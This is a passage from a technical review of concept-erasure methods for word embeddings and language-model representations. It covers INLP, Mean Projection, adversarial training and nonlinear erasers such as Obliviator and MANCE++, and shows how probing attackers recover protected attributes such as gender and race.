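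Mean Projection also disturbed the vectors less than INLP did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words before and after each method. Mean Projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours and INLP changed 43. The difference was even clearer for first names. The nearest neighbours of "Robert" were originally "Richard", "William" and "James". Mean Projection kept all three, but after INLP the nearest was "Pattinson", the surname of the film actor Robert Pattinson.

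| Measure on GloVe vectors | Original | INLP, 35 rounds | Mean Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy, two groups | 100% | 49.3% | 50.6% |
| Neural network accuracy | – | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings (SimLex-999) | 0.373 | 0.489 | 0.385 |
| WEAT score, career and family | 0.738 | 0.008 | 0.173 |
| WEAT score, mathematics and arts | 0.584 | 0.084 | 0.191 |
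| WEAT score, science and arts | 0.467 | −0.310 | 0.110 |

INLP did better on human similarity ratings and on two of the three WEAT scores. On the third, it reversed the association, leaving men's names closer to the arts than women's names. Ravfogel and colleagues' significance test could not have detected this, because it is one-sided and does not distinguish a reversed association from no association.

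Ravfogel and colleagues were puzzled that INLP improved agreement with human similarity ratings, since a projection only removes information. They speculated that many words have a large gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by following Mean Projection with 34 projections along random directions, and repeating the procedure 500 times. The average agreement with human ratings rose to 0.478, close to INLP's 0.489. Even 35 random projections without any gender-based step raised it to 0.447, so most of the improvement has nothing to do with gender.

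Applying the random projections after Mean Projection also lowered the WEAT scores to about INLP's level for career and family, and close to zero for science. But random projections of the original vectors usually raised the scores slightly, so lowering them required a step aimed at gender first. Haghighatkhah and colleagues conclude that INLP's later rounds mainly reduce the number of dimensions.

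*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) offers a likely explanation. A few directions with high variance dominate cosine similarity in many embeddings, and whitening the vectors equalizes the variance across directions. In one version of GloVe, whitening raised agreement with the same human ratings from 0.297 to 0.380 without using any gender labels. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' method of choosing random directions favoured those with high variance, so their projections probably had a similar effect. Whitening also changed whether WEAT results were statistically significant in 22 of 70 combinations of model and test.

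WEAT is also sensitive to the choice of words. With a single word in each set, Ethayarajh and colleagues found "door" significantly more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they were "man" and "woman". The debiasing tests use larger sets, usually eight words each, but a change in a WEAT score is still weak evidence that an eraser has removed gender.

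### From geometry to harm

Gonen and Goldberg describe how a classifier trained on biased past decisions about résumés could use the gender information left in the vectors to favour words with male associations, including words it had not seen in training. Their experiments show that the vectors would allow this, but did not include training such a classifier. Whether a real one would behave this way depends on its training data, its task and the other words in each document. Hard debiasing also deliberately leaves gender in words such as "she", so a classifier that reads whole documents may be able to detect gender from those words alone.

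Bias scores computed from word vectors do not reliably predict bias in applications. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found no consistent relationship between the two. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) matched the word lists to each application and found that some correlations were moderate to high and others close to zero. For language models that generate text, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, found a strong relationship when they measured the probabilities of next words instead of distances between vectors. Katô and Miyao add that it is unclear what harm a vector score represents, whereas a hate-speech detector that wrongly flags African-American English censors the people who write in it.

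## Attacks on adversarially trained encoders

Unlike the post-hoc erasers in the last few sections, adversarial training is meant to remove the attribute while the encoder is still learning. Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that the adversary can fail to predict the attribute even when the encoder's representations still contain it.

### The training loop

Three networks train together. The encoder turns each input into a representation, the task classifier predicts the main label from it, and the adversary predicts the protected attribute from it. (R-LACE plays a linear version of this game, with a projection in place of the encoder.) If L_task and L_adv are the losses of the two classifiers, the goals are:

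- adversary: minimise L_adv
- encoder and task classifier: minimise L_task − λL_adv

The positive number λ sets how much weight the encoder gives to hiding the attribute.

Standard training software lowers a single loss for every part of a network, but here the adversary must lower L_adv while the encoder raises it. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this problem by placing a gradient reversal layer between the two. In the forward pass, which computes the predictions, the layer leaves its input unchanged, so the adversary receives the same vector as the task classifier. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each number affects the loss. The adversary updates its weights as usual, and the reversal layer multiplies the gradient it receives from the adversary by −λ before passing it to the encoder.

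Suppose a small increase in one coordinate of the representation would lower the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the gain of 0.3 exceeds the penalty of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the encoder raises the coordinate. With λ = 1, the penalty of 0.4 exceeds the gain, so the encoder lowers it. With λ = 0, the adversary's loss has no effect on the encoder.

### A new attacker on a frozen encoder

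Elazar and Goldberg tested this method on tweets. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and updates a running summary. They used its final state as the representation. The task classifier and the adversary were neural networks with one hidden layer each. One task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. The researchers derived these labels from emojis, which they then deleted. The other task was to predict whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The race labels came from the DIAL corpus, and the gender and age labels from PAN16, a collection of tweets by 436 people. Every dataset had equal numbers of each task label and each attribute label, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

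After training, the researchers froze the encoder, discarded the adversary and trained an attacker on the encoder's vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and development tweets, but it did not have to contend with an encoder that kept changing in response to it, as the adversary had.

For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy stayed near 50% for most of training, while the attacker reached 56.0%. The last column of the table gives the attacker's margin over chance as a share of its margin without adversarial training.

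| Task and attribute | Task accuracy without / with adversary | Attacker without adversary | Attacker with adversary | Leakage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% / 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% / 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% / 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% / 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage in one case and about a sixth in another. The adversary's own accuracy was within about four percentage points of chance in all four cases, so it barely reflected these differences.

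Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the gap arose because the encoder and adversary had overfitted, removing the protected attribute only from the tweets they trained on. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the attribute could still be recovered from the training tweets too. On 166,000 further tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker for sentiment and race did better than before, at 59.7%.

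Elazar and Goldberg also looked for the source of the leak by combining parts of a leaky encoder and a better-guarded one. With the guarded LSTM and the leaky word vectors, the attacker's accuracy was 59.3%. With the leaky LSTM and the guarded word vectors, it was 67.8%, so most of the leakage came from how the LSTM combined words. Rare words may have contributed too. Tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that training updated the rare words' vectors too few times to remove the signal.

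### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways. The default had 300 hidden units and λ = 1.

**Larger adversaries.** The experiments covered adversaries with between 500 and 8,000 hidden units. For sentiment and race, no larger adversary outperformed the default. For gender, 8,000 units lowered the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units lowered it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, which is higher than with no adversary.

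Raising the weight λ to 1.5 lowered the attacker's accuracy for gender to 54.9%. For sentiment and race, raising λ to 3 increased leakage, and at λ = 5 the task classifier did no better than chance. For age, λ = 5 gave the lowest leakage, 53.2%, but task accuracy fell to 69.0%.

An encoder can be trained against several adversaries at once, since different adversaries might pick up different traces of the attribute. Training with five lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age, but it was less stable. With ten, the model could not learn the main task.

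No setting worked best everywhere, and none stopped the leakage completely. Some of the improvements may be due to chance, because the researchers compared many settings on the same 10,000 development tweets. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, and results also vary between training runs.

### Why an adversary at chance is weak evidence

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) bases the method on a theory in which two distributions are close if no classifier of a given family can tell them apart. For two equally large groups, the estimated distance is 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. It is 0 for a classifier at chance and 2 for a perfect one. The adversary's 49.0% accuracy on sentiment and race gives a distance of about zero, while the attacker's 56.0% gives 0.24.

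The attacker's figure is the better estimate because the distance between the groups depends on the best classifier in the family. Ganin and Lempitsky acknowledged that the adversary's loss measures the difference between the groups only if the adversary is optimally trained, and that the representations keep changing during training.

A toy example shows how an adversary can end up at chance while the attribute is fully exposed. Suppose the encoder gives every woman the value a and every man the value −a, and the adversary assigns a person with value x the probability σ(wx) of being a woman. Both a and w start at 1, so the adversary is right about everyone. Training then proceeds as follows:

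1. The encoder lowers a to raise the adversary's loss.
2. At a = 0 the two groups are identical and gender is erased. But w is still positive, so the adversary's loss rises further if women's values become negative, and the encoder keeps lowering a.
3. The adversary is now wrong about everyone, so it lowers w.
4. When w reaches 0, the adversary gives everyone a probability of one half. By then a is about −1.4, and a new attacker could identify everyone's gender.

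With λ = 1 and very small steps of equal size, a² + w² stays at 2, so the two networks circle the solution, a = w = 0, and never reach it.

Elazar and Goldberg's networks had hundreds of dimensions and a task to learn, so they may have behaved differently. But the adversary and attacker had the same architecture and data, so the optimisation is the most likely reason for the gap. The evidence for this is indirect, and two remedies aimed at the optimisation brought no further improvement. One was to restart the adversary at intervals, and the other was to train it for a while before the encoder began to respond.

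In *PASS*, a 2025 paper on removing private attributes from shared data, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, express the problem in terms of mutual information. If P(Z | X) is the true probability of the attribute given the representation and Q(Z | X) is the adversary's estimate, then

I(X; Z) − I_adv(X; Z) = E[KL(P(Z | X) ‖ Q(Z | X))] ≥ 0.

Here I_adv is the information the adversary extracts, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. I_adv is therefore only a lower bound on the leakage. An encoder can reduce I_adv by removing information or by making the adversary's estimates worse, and the training objective rewards both equally. In step 4 of the toy example, I_adv is zero although the representation holds the full bit of information about gender.

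*RESFL* (2025) uses gradient reversal to protect sensitive attributes. It derives a guarantee against every attacker, but only if the training adversary can represent any function and reaches its optimum. A finite network trained in the ordinary way is not guaranteed to meet either condition.

### Does the leak extend beyond the sample?

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) examined what the attackers had learned. A phrase such as "as a mother" indicates gender in almost any text, but other patterns hold only in one collection of texts, or by coincidence. PAN16 has only 436 authors, so an attacker could gain accuracy by learning the habits and topics of particular people.

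Barrett and colleagues repeated the mention experiments for gender and age but did not retest race. They tested the attackers on text by PAN16 authors missing from the training data and on several other collections.

| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
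| Crowdflower tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Outside PAN16, most attackers did little better than chance, even on encoders trained without an adversary. People also found few cues. When 28 volunteers rated the tweets for which the attackers had predicted the author's gender most confidently, their average ratings for tweets by men and by women did not differ significantly. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on correlations specific to the sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new data.

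This means Elazar and Goldberg's results for gender and age no longer show that an encoder trained to detect mentions learns general signs of these attributes. Their main claim, that adversarial training does not always remove bias, is less affected, because the attacker still recovered information that the adversary had missed in the same vectors. Barrett and colleagues call their own findings "orthogonal" to this claim. The race results also still hold, though DIAL's text-based labels make race easier to detect.

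The transfer test also has limits. The PAN16 attackers stayed a few points above chance on authors who were not in their training data, so they had learned more than individual habits. An attacker trained on tweets may fail on hotel reviews because gender shows up differently there. Testing whether the reviews' vectors contain gender would require training a new attacker on them.

How much a sample-specific leak matters depends on the purpose of the erasure. A hiring model has to treat new applicants fairly, so a pattern confined to the training sample matters less. A privacy attacker, however, may have labelled examples from the same source as the targets, like the hospital that knows which of its own patients had chest tubes.

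### Fresh attackers in 2025 and 2026

Gradient reversal is still in use. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies it to RoBERTa and varies the adversarial weight from 0 to 1 to measure the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) use adversarial training to predict the age of mice from gene activity while suppressing information about other attributes, so that the predictions generalize better to new datasets. Some researchers now test with attackers stronger than the training adversary. For example, *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) uses a separate probe with about twice the adversary's capacity.

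Chen and colleagues attacked six adversarially trained methods that alter data before people share it. The training loop is the same as for encoders, although these methods edit the data rather than a hidden layer. The data were phone motion recordings from 24 people, and the methods had to hide gender and identity while preserving the activity, such as walking. The attacker ran labelled recordings through the finished system and trained a new classifier on the output. Accuracy is scaled below from 0 (always guessing the most common label) to 100 (a classifier trained on the original data).

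| Method | Gender, training adversary | Gender, new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| ADV | 14.2 | 62.9 |
| GAP | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| MSDA | 0.0 | 65.4 |
| BDQ | 18.2 | 56.0 |
| PPDAR | 0.2 | 65.7 |
| MaSS | 1.3 | 65.1 |

The adversaries' scores ranked the methods almost in reverse. BDQ had the highest score during training but leaked the least to a new attacker.

Barrett and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the same 24 people appear in the training and test recordings and an attacker could infer gender by recognising individuals. But new attackers also scored at least 83 for gender on a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces. Chen and colleagues had a reason to look for weaknesses, since they were proposing a rival method that replaces each record with another real one. But their attack was simple and required no knowledge of how the system works inside.

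The problem persists with larger language models. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* compares a new post-hoc eraser with earlier methods, including Adversarial Scrubbing, which fine-tunes BERT against an adversary. On fine-tuned BERT, even with the best of the earlier methods, nonlinear attackers still predicted race from DIAL tweets at 12 points above chance in the mention task and 13 points above chance in the sentiment task.

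Two studies from 2026 report better results. *TrustCLIP* (2026) trains image features to resist reconstruction of the original picture, and two kinds of attacker not used in training also failed to reconstruct it. But one of them had been trained only on unprotected features, which makes it easier to resist than a new attacker trained on the protected ones. Hiding a picture's details is also a different goal from hiding a protected attribute.

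*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a system that compresses images for transmission over a noisy channel. While the encoder trains, the system repeatedly refits a projection that removes the protected attribute. On photographs of faces, a deeper attacker trained from scratch on the frozen encoder recovered the attribute with 57.8% accuracy, about the same as the attacker used during training. The researchers caution that testing one deeper attacker does not establish protection against every nonlinear attacker. Task accuracy was 86.3% when they refitted the projection during training, compared with 60.7% when they applied it only afterwards.

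## Attacks by nonlinear classifiers and erasers built to resist them

Post-hoc erasers need the same scrutiny as adversarially trained encoders. How much of a concept seems to survive erasure depends on the attacker and the data used in the test.

### Three measurements of the same vectors

He and colleagues attacked the LEACE-edited face photographs described earlier with both linear probes and neural networks. The photographs come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures labelled with 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing earrings. The researchers fitted the eraser on one group of people, trained the attackers on a second and tested them on a third. The AUROCs below are averages over the 85 pairs of attributes, and the ranges cover the four image models.

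| Attacker | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on the eraser's own fitting data | The same data | Exactly 0.5 |
| Linear probe | New people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | New people | 0.863–0.903 |

The equal-means theorem guarantees the score of exactly 0.5 no matter how much nonlinear information the vectors still hold, so an audit that measures nothing else confirms only that the software works.

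The linear probe does slightly better on new people because of finite-sample error in LEACE's estimate of the difference between the group means. After whitening, each coordinate of an estimate from n examples has an error variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)), where p is the share of examples with the attribute. The squared distance left between the true means is therefore about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)), provided that the original signal was strong. If both groups are Gaussian, the best possible linear attacker has an AUROC of

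Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. He and colleagues treat this as a rough upper limit, because a real attacker has to find the leftover direction from its own data. The CelebA vectors have 768 dimensions, and each eraser saw about 93,000 images. For an attribute that half the people have, the formula gives 0.55, close to the measured values. Rare attributes are harder to erase. With about 11,000 chest X-rays, of which 7% show a tube, the limit is 0.76.

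Fitting the eraser on more data would shrink this error but would barely affect the neural network's accuracy, because the network can use any difference in spread or shape between the groups. A small network likewise recovered most gender labels from the GloVe vectors that INLP had edited.

A nonlinear attacker can also fail because it is hard to train, even when the protected information is still in the vectors. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* tests a simplified version of its eraser that trains a single network without the usual repeated refinement. It reduced neural-network attackers to chance accuracy, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel was still right about 80% of the time on the same vectors. The neural networks reached a similar accuracy once the vectors were compressed into fewer dimensions.

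One evaluation attacks every eraser with ten classifiers (three training runs of a neural network and seven support vector machines) and reports the highest accuracy. It also tests whether a network with five hidden layers can memorise the concept labels of its own training examples. Failure to memorise is better evidence of erasure than failure on new data, because it suggests the groups overlap. But in a high-dimensional space, a sufficiently flexible classifier can memorise almost anything, so the result of this test also depends on which classifier is used.

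### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

In the four-cluster example from the section on proofs, women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The group means are equal, but the product x₁x₂ is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors as the dot product of longer lists of features computed from them. The features of a quadratic kernel include products such as x₁x₂, so a boundary that is flat in the feature space can be curved in the original space. In 2022, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues extended R-LACE to such feature spaces, where a projection is still trained against a linear predictor. Their eraser protected against attackers that used the same kernel, but not against other nonlinear attackers.

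One reason is that an attacker can rebuild an erased feature from those that remain, as in the four-cluster example. With the features (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂), the group means differ only in the third coordinate, so a linear eraser sets it to zero and leaves (x₁, x₂, 0). No linear classifier can then recover gender from these features, but an attacker who multiplies the first two coordinates recovers it perfectly.

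*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* argues more generally that linear erasure in a feature space guarantees independence only if the features are roughly Gaussian. This objection also applies to the kernel version of SAL, and the guarantee for Fair PCA depends on a similar condition.

### Moving vectors to a classifier's boundary

Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), which Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov published in 2023, extends INLP to nonlinear classifiers. Each round trains a neural network f whose output is positive for one group and negative for the other, then moves every vector towards the boundary f(x) = 0 with a Newton step:

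x ← x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which f's output rises fastest. If f is linear and has no constant term, this formula is INLP's projection, which moves every vector exactly onto the boundary.

A curved boundary is harder to reach. Suppose the network has learned f(x) = x₁x₂ in the four-cluster example. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the step moves the point to (0.5, 0.5). The other three points also move halfway to the origin, so all four clusters stay in their original quadrants and a newly trained network could separate the groups as well as before. Further rounds bring the clusters closer together, which also destroys the information about which quadrant each point came from.

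### Matching the groups' distributions

An eraser can try to stop every classifier at once by giving both groups the same distribution. The density-matching method of Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learns an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' distributions as hard to distinguish as possible. In the four-cluster example, projecting onto the horizontal axis is enough, because it puts half of each group at 1 and half at −1, so no attacker can tell women from men better than chance. The user chooses how many dimensions to remove. Because the edit is a linear projection, it may have to remove many dimensions when the groups differ in complicated ways.

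Obliviator uses neural networks instead of a projection. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is large when inputs with similar vectors tend to share a label. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH),

where K holds the similarities between vectors, L holds the similarities between labels, and H subtracts averages. For two equally large groups, with a label similarity of 1 for members of the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC is a quarter of the gap between the average similarity within groups and the average similarity across them. In the four-cluster example, if the dot product measures similarity, both averages are zero and HSIC finds nothing. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/4), the averages are 0.57 and 0.37, so HSIC is 0.05. For Gaussian kernels and others known as characteristic kernels, the true value of HSIC is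 zero only when the vectors and the concept are fully independent.

Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train a small neural network whose output has a low HSIC with the concept but a high HSIC with the original vectors, with the network's own input and, if they are available, with the task labels.
2. From the network's output, compute new features that covary strongly with the same things but have zero covariance with the concept. These features become the input to the next network.

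Feature selection matters because HSIC sums many forms of dependence into one number, which the network can lower by discarding task information that contributes little to it. Selecting new features makes this information more prominent before the next round. When the developers trained a single network without the loop, both gender and profession accuracy fell at first and then oscillated, and erasure remained incomplete.

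Erasing gradually also shows how long each further drop in an attacker's accuracy takes. On BERT's biography vectors, without task labels, lowering accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, while going from 60% to chance took 324 seconds, two thirds of the total. When BERT had first been fine-tuned to predict profession, going from 63% to chance took 4,226 of 4,364 seconds.

The loss of task accuracy varies a great deal. On tweets where race and sentiment were balanced, lowering race accuracy to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. The loss grew as race and sentiment became more correlated.

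HSIC can be low even when much of the information remains. If every coordinate in the four-cluster example shrinks to a tenth of its size and the kernel stays the same, HSIC falls by a factor of about 4,000, but an attacker can undo the shrinking and identify everyone's gender. Obliviator therefore normalises its vectors, and its developers rely on trained attackers rather than the HSIC value as evidence of erasure. They acknowledge they have no theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure.

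### Edits that stay near natural data

Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from its input, so it may not fit back into the model that produced the vectors. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, edit vectors within their original space. They start from the idea that natural representations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An edit that leaves this surface could damage other concepts, so they restrict each edit to directions in which natural vectors vary. Each round has three steps:

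1. For each vector, find its nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these neighbours differ.
2. Compute the gradient of a neural network that predicts the concept. Keep only the part along those directions, with more weight on directions in which the neighbours differ more, and rescale it to a direction u of length 1.
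3. Replace x with x − λ(x·u)u, where λ is as large as possible without moving the vector more than a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

The method runs for 60 rounds and trains a new network every eight rounds. Its strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE to equalise the groups' means, then flattens the two directions in which their covariances differ most. These two steps are enough for some concepts, such as sycophancy (a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), where they reduced the attacker's performance almost to chance. For gender, they left it 14.8 points above chance, and the later rounds reduced this gap to 1.0 point.

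Avitan and colleagues attribute the improvement to staying near the surface. They tested this with a variant that had the same preliminary steps and a similar loop, but unrestricted gradients. It left attackers 5.7 to 10.0 points above chance, depending on how much damage to other concepts the researchers allowed. However, the variant also replaced the individually chosen step sizes with a constant λ of 29.31, the average for MANCE++. A λ of 1 removes a vector's component along u, while 29.31 reverses the component and makes it 28 times as large. MANCE++ uses such large values only when the component is tiny, since otherwise the vector would move too far. The variant may have failed because of its step size, so the experiment is weak evidence that staying near the surface caused the improvement.

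### Reconstruction with the concept supplied

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress and then reconstruct their input. The encoder r turns a vector X into the erased representation r(X). The decoder D receives r(X) together with the true concept label Z and tries to rebuild X. Training minimises

E‖X − D(r(X), Z)‖² + λ HSIC(r(X), Z).

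Because the decoder receives the concept as an input, the encoder doesn't need to store it, only everything else. The method uses no task labels. In the four-cluster example, the encoder could output x₁ alone. The decoder would then reconstruct every point exactly by setting x₂ = x₁ for women and x₂ = −x₁ for men.

The theory behind this design concerns how much information an eraser can keep. If r(X) is independent of Z, then

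I(X; r(X)) = H(X | Z) − H(X | r(X), Z).

The last term is the uncertainty left about the original vector when both the erased vector and the concept are known. Perfect reconstruction makes it zero, so r(X) keeps H(X | Z) bits, the most any deterministic eraser can keep while its output is independent of the concept. In the four-cluster example, the position carries 2 bits and r(X) keeps 1.

This theorem shows that reconstruction prevents unnecessary losses, but it assumes independence and does not show that training will achieve it. It also assumes that the concept varies independently of all the other content of the vectors, which is rarely true of gender and profession.

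The developers tested this last assumption on artificial data. Each vector came from three hidden numbers and a concept with four values, and the developers varied how strongly the concept depended on the first number. Attackers' accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25% throughout. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, but information about the first gradually disappeared as the concept depended on it more strongly.

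### Comparisons under matching conditions

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own attackers, data splits and rules for choosing the final result. Two direct comparisons with Obliviator avoid most of these problems.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compares the autoencoder with Obliviator on biography vectors from four language models. The table gives the accuracy of predicting profession after each method has reduced an attacker's accuracy on gender to about the same level. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time.

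| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% without task labels, 61% with them |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder preserved more in every case, though it never saw the professions during erasure. Its advantage was smaller on the tweets, where it roughly matched the version of Obliviator that used task labels at predicting mentions. The Llama figures are less informative about full erasure, because the attacker still scored about nine points above chance.

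The other comparison comes from Avitan and colleagues, who tested 119 settings. Of these, 39 combine 13 language models with three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety), and the other 80 use face images. Each setting also has control concepts that the eraser should preserve, such as profession when the target is gender. For each method, they took the result closest to chance among those that lowered control accuracy by no more than a fixed amount. The table covers the language settings. "At chance" means within half a point of always guessing the most common label.

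| Method | Average points above chance, control loss up to 1 point | At chance | Average points above chance, control loss up to 5 points | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

The denominators differ because some methods had no result within the limit in some settings. The figures for Obliviator are uncertain. They show it staying within the 5-point limit in 39 settings, with an average leak of 4.0 points, but a different table in the paper counts only 13 such settings, all at chance.

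MANCE++ outperforms Obliviator most clearly on gender. When a control loss of up to 5 points was allowed, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance for 12 of the 13 language models, and Obliviator did so for none. On the face images, using the control attributes most closely correlated with the target, MANCE++ kept the control loss within 3 points for 34 of 40 attributes and Obliviator for 15.

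However, an average of 0.0 is probably too favourable. Avitan and colleagues evaluate every round on the test examples and report the one closest to chance. With 2,400 test examples, each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, so the best of 60 rounds can look better than it is. Their attacker is also a single type of small neural network, trained for at most 200 steps. Obliviator's developers found that such networks can miss information that a support vector machine recovers. The ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute values, since all the methods were tested against the same attacker and the iterative methods had the same choice of rounds.

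It is not yet known whether MANCE++ or the autoencoder is better. The autoencoder was not tested against MANCE++, and Avitan and colleagues used a sample of 12,000 biographies and mostly different language models. The choice may also depend on speed and output space. MANCE++ took about eight minutes in a test where LEACE took four seconds, and it must search for neighbours again for each new vector it edits. The autoencoder's encoder edits new vectors in a single pass, but its output is in a different space from the original vectors.

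### What perfect erasure must destroy

Even an ideal eraser must remove some task information when the task and the concept are correlated. In the chest X-rays, 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. If the vectors are independent of the tube, any diagnosis based on them alone must be positive equally often in both groups. A diagnosis that is positive for 11% of each group would miss a collapsed lung in at least 77% of the patients with tubes. A higher rate would shift some of the errors to the other patients, but the two groups' error rates would always add up to at least 77 percentage points. Because few patients have tubes, the overall error rate could still be as low as 6%.

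He and colleagues prove a related result for cases where the concept and the task are associated. If the vectors left after erasure are independent of the concept but still carry information about the task, anyone who knows the true task label can learn something about the concept from them.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* reports that erasing gender from DeepSeek's vectors reduced profession accuracy much less than erasing it from BERT's. The paper infers that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and is not necessarily inherent in the world. Better representations can certainly reduce the loss of accuracy, but as long as men and women hold different jobs, no representation can be independent of gender and also identify every profession correctly.

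*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) examines what conditions the data and the eraser must meet to keep as much information as possible. For example, suppose that the women's vectors take two equally likely values and the men's take three other equally likely values. A deterministic eraser can divide the women only into halves and the men only into thirds, so the two distributions match only if everyone gets the same vector. This loses all information, although H(X | Z), the entropy of the vectors given gender, is 1.29 bits. A randomized eraser can keep 0.83 bits by splitting both groups evenly between two vectors, A and B. It sends one of the women's values to A and the other to B, and it sends one of the men's values to A, another to B and the third to either with equal probability.

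The autoencoder's assumptions exclude such cases. If the concept is independent of all the other content, the groups' distributions differ only in the concept, so matching them removes no other information.

An encoder that keeps the most information can still fail to keep the right information. Suppose that surgeons and nurses are equally common among both men and women. An encoder could give male surgeons and female nurses one vector, and female surgeons and male nurses another. The vectors are then independent of gender, and a decoder can recover the profession perfectly, but only if it knows the gender. This encoder satisfies the theorem just as well as one that stores the profession directly. The developers add an assumption that rules out such swaps when they prove results about changing a concept, but not when they prove that information is preserved. The measured profession accuracies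 are therefore essential evidence that training finds a useful solution.

### Could any eraser stop every attacker?

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing a concept so that no attacker can recover it, without destroying other information, is intractable in general. Their argument supposes that some coordinates of a vector hold an encrypted copy of a person's gender. Anyone with the key can read it, so an eraser that protects against all attackers has to remove it. But well-encrypted data is practically indistinguishable from random noise, so an eraser without the key cannot identify those coordinates, even with many labelled examples. To be safe, it would have to delete everything that looks random.

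The newer erasers don't refute this conjecture. HSIC computed on the whole population would be above zero for the encrypted vectors, but on any realistic sample it would be indistinguishable from noise. Obliviator's developers say they assume the dependence between vectors and concept is smooth, meaning that similar vectors tend to have similar labels. Encryption is designed to violate this assumption. The autoencoder also relies on HSIC, and MANCE can remove only what its own classifiers learn to detect.

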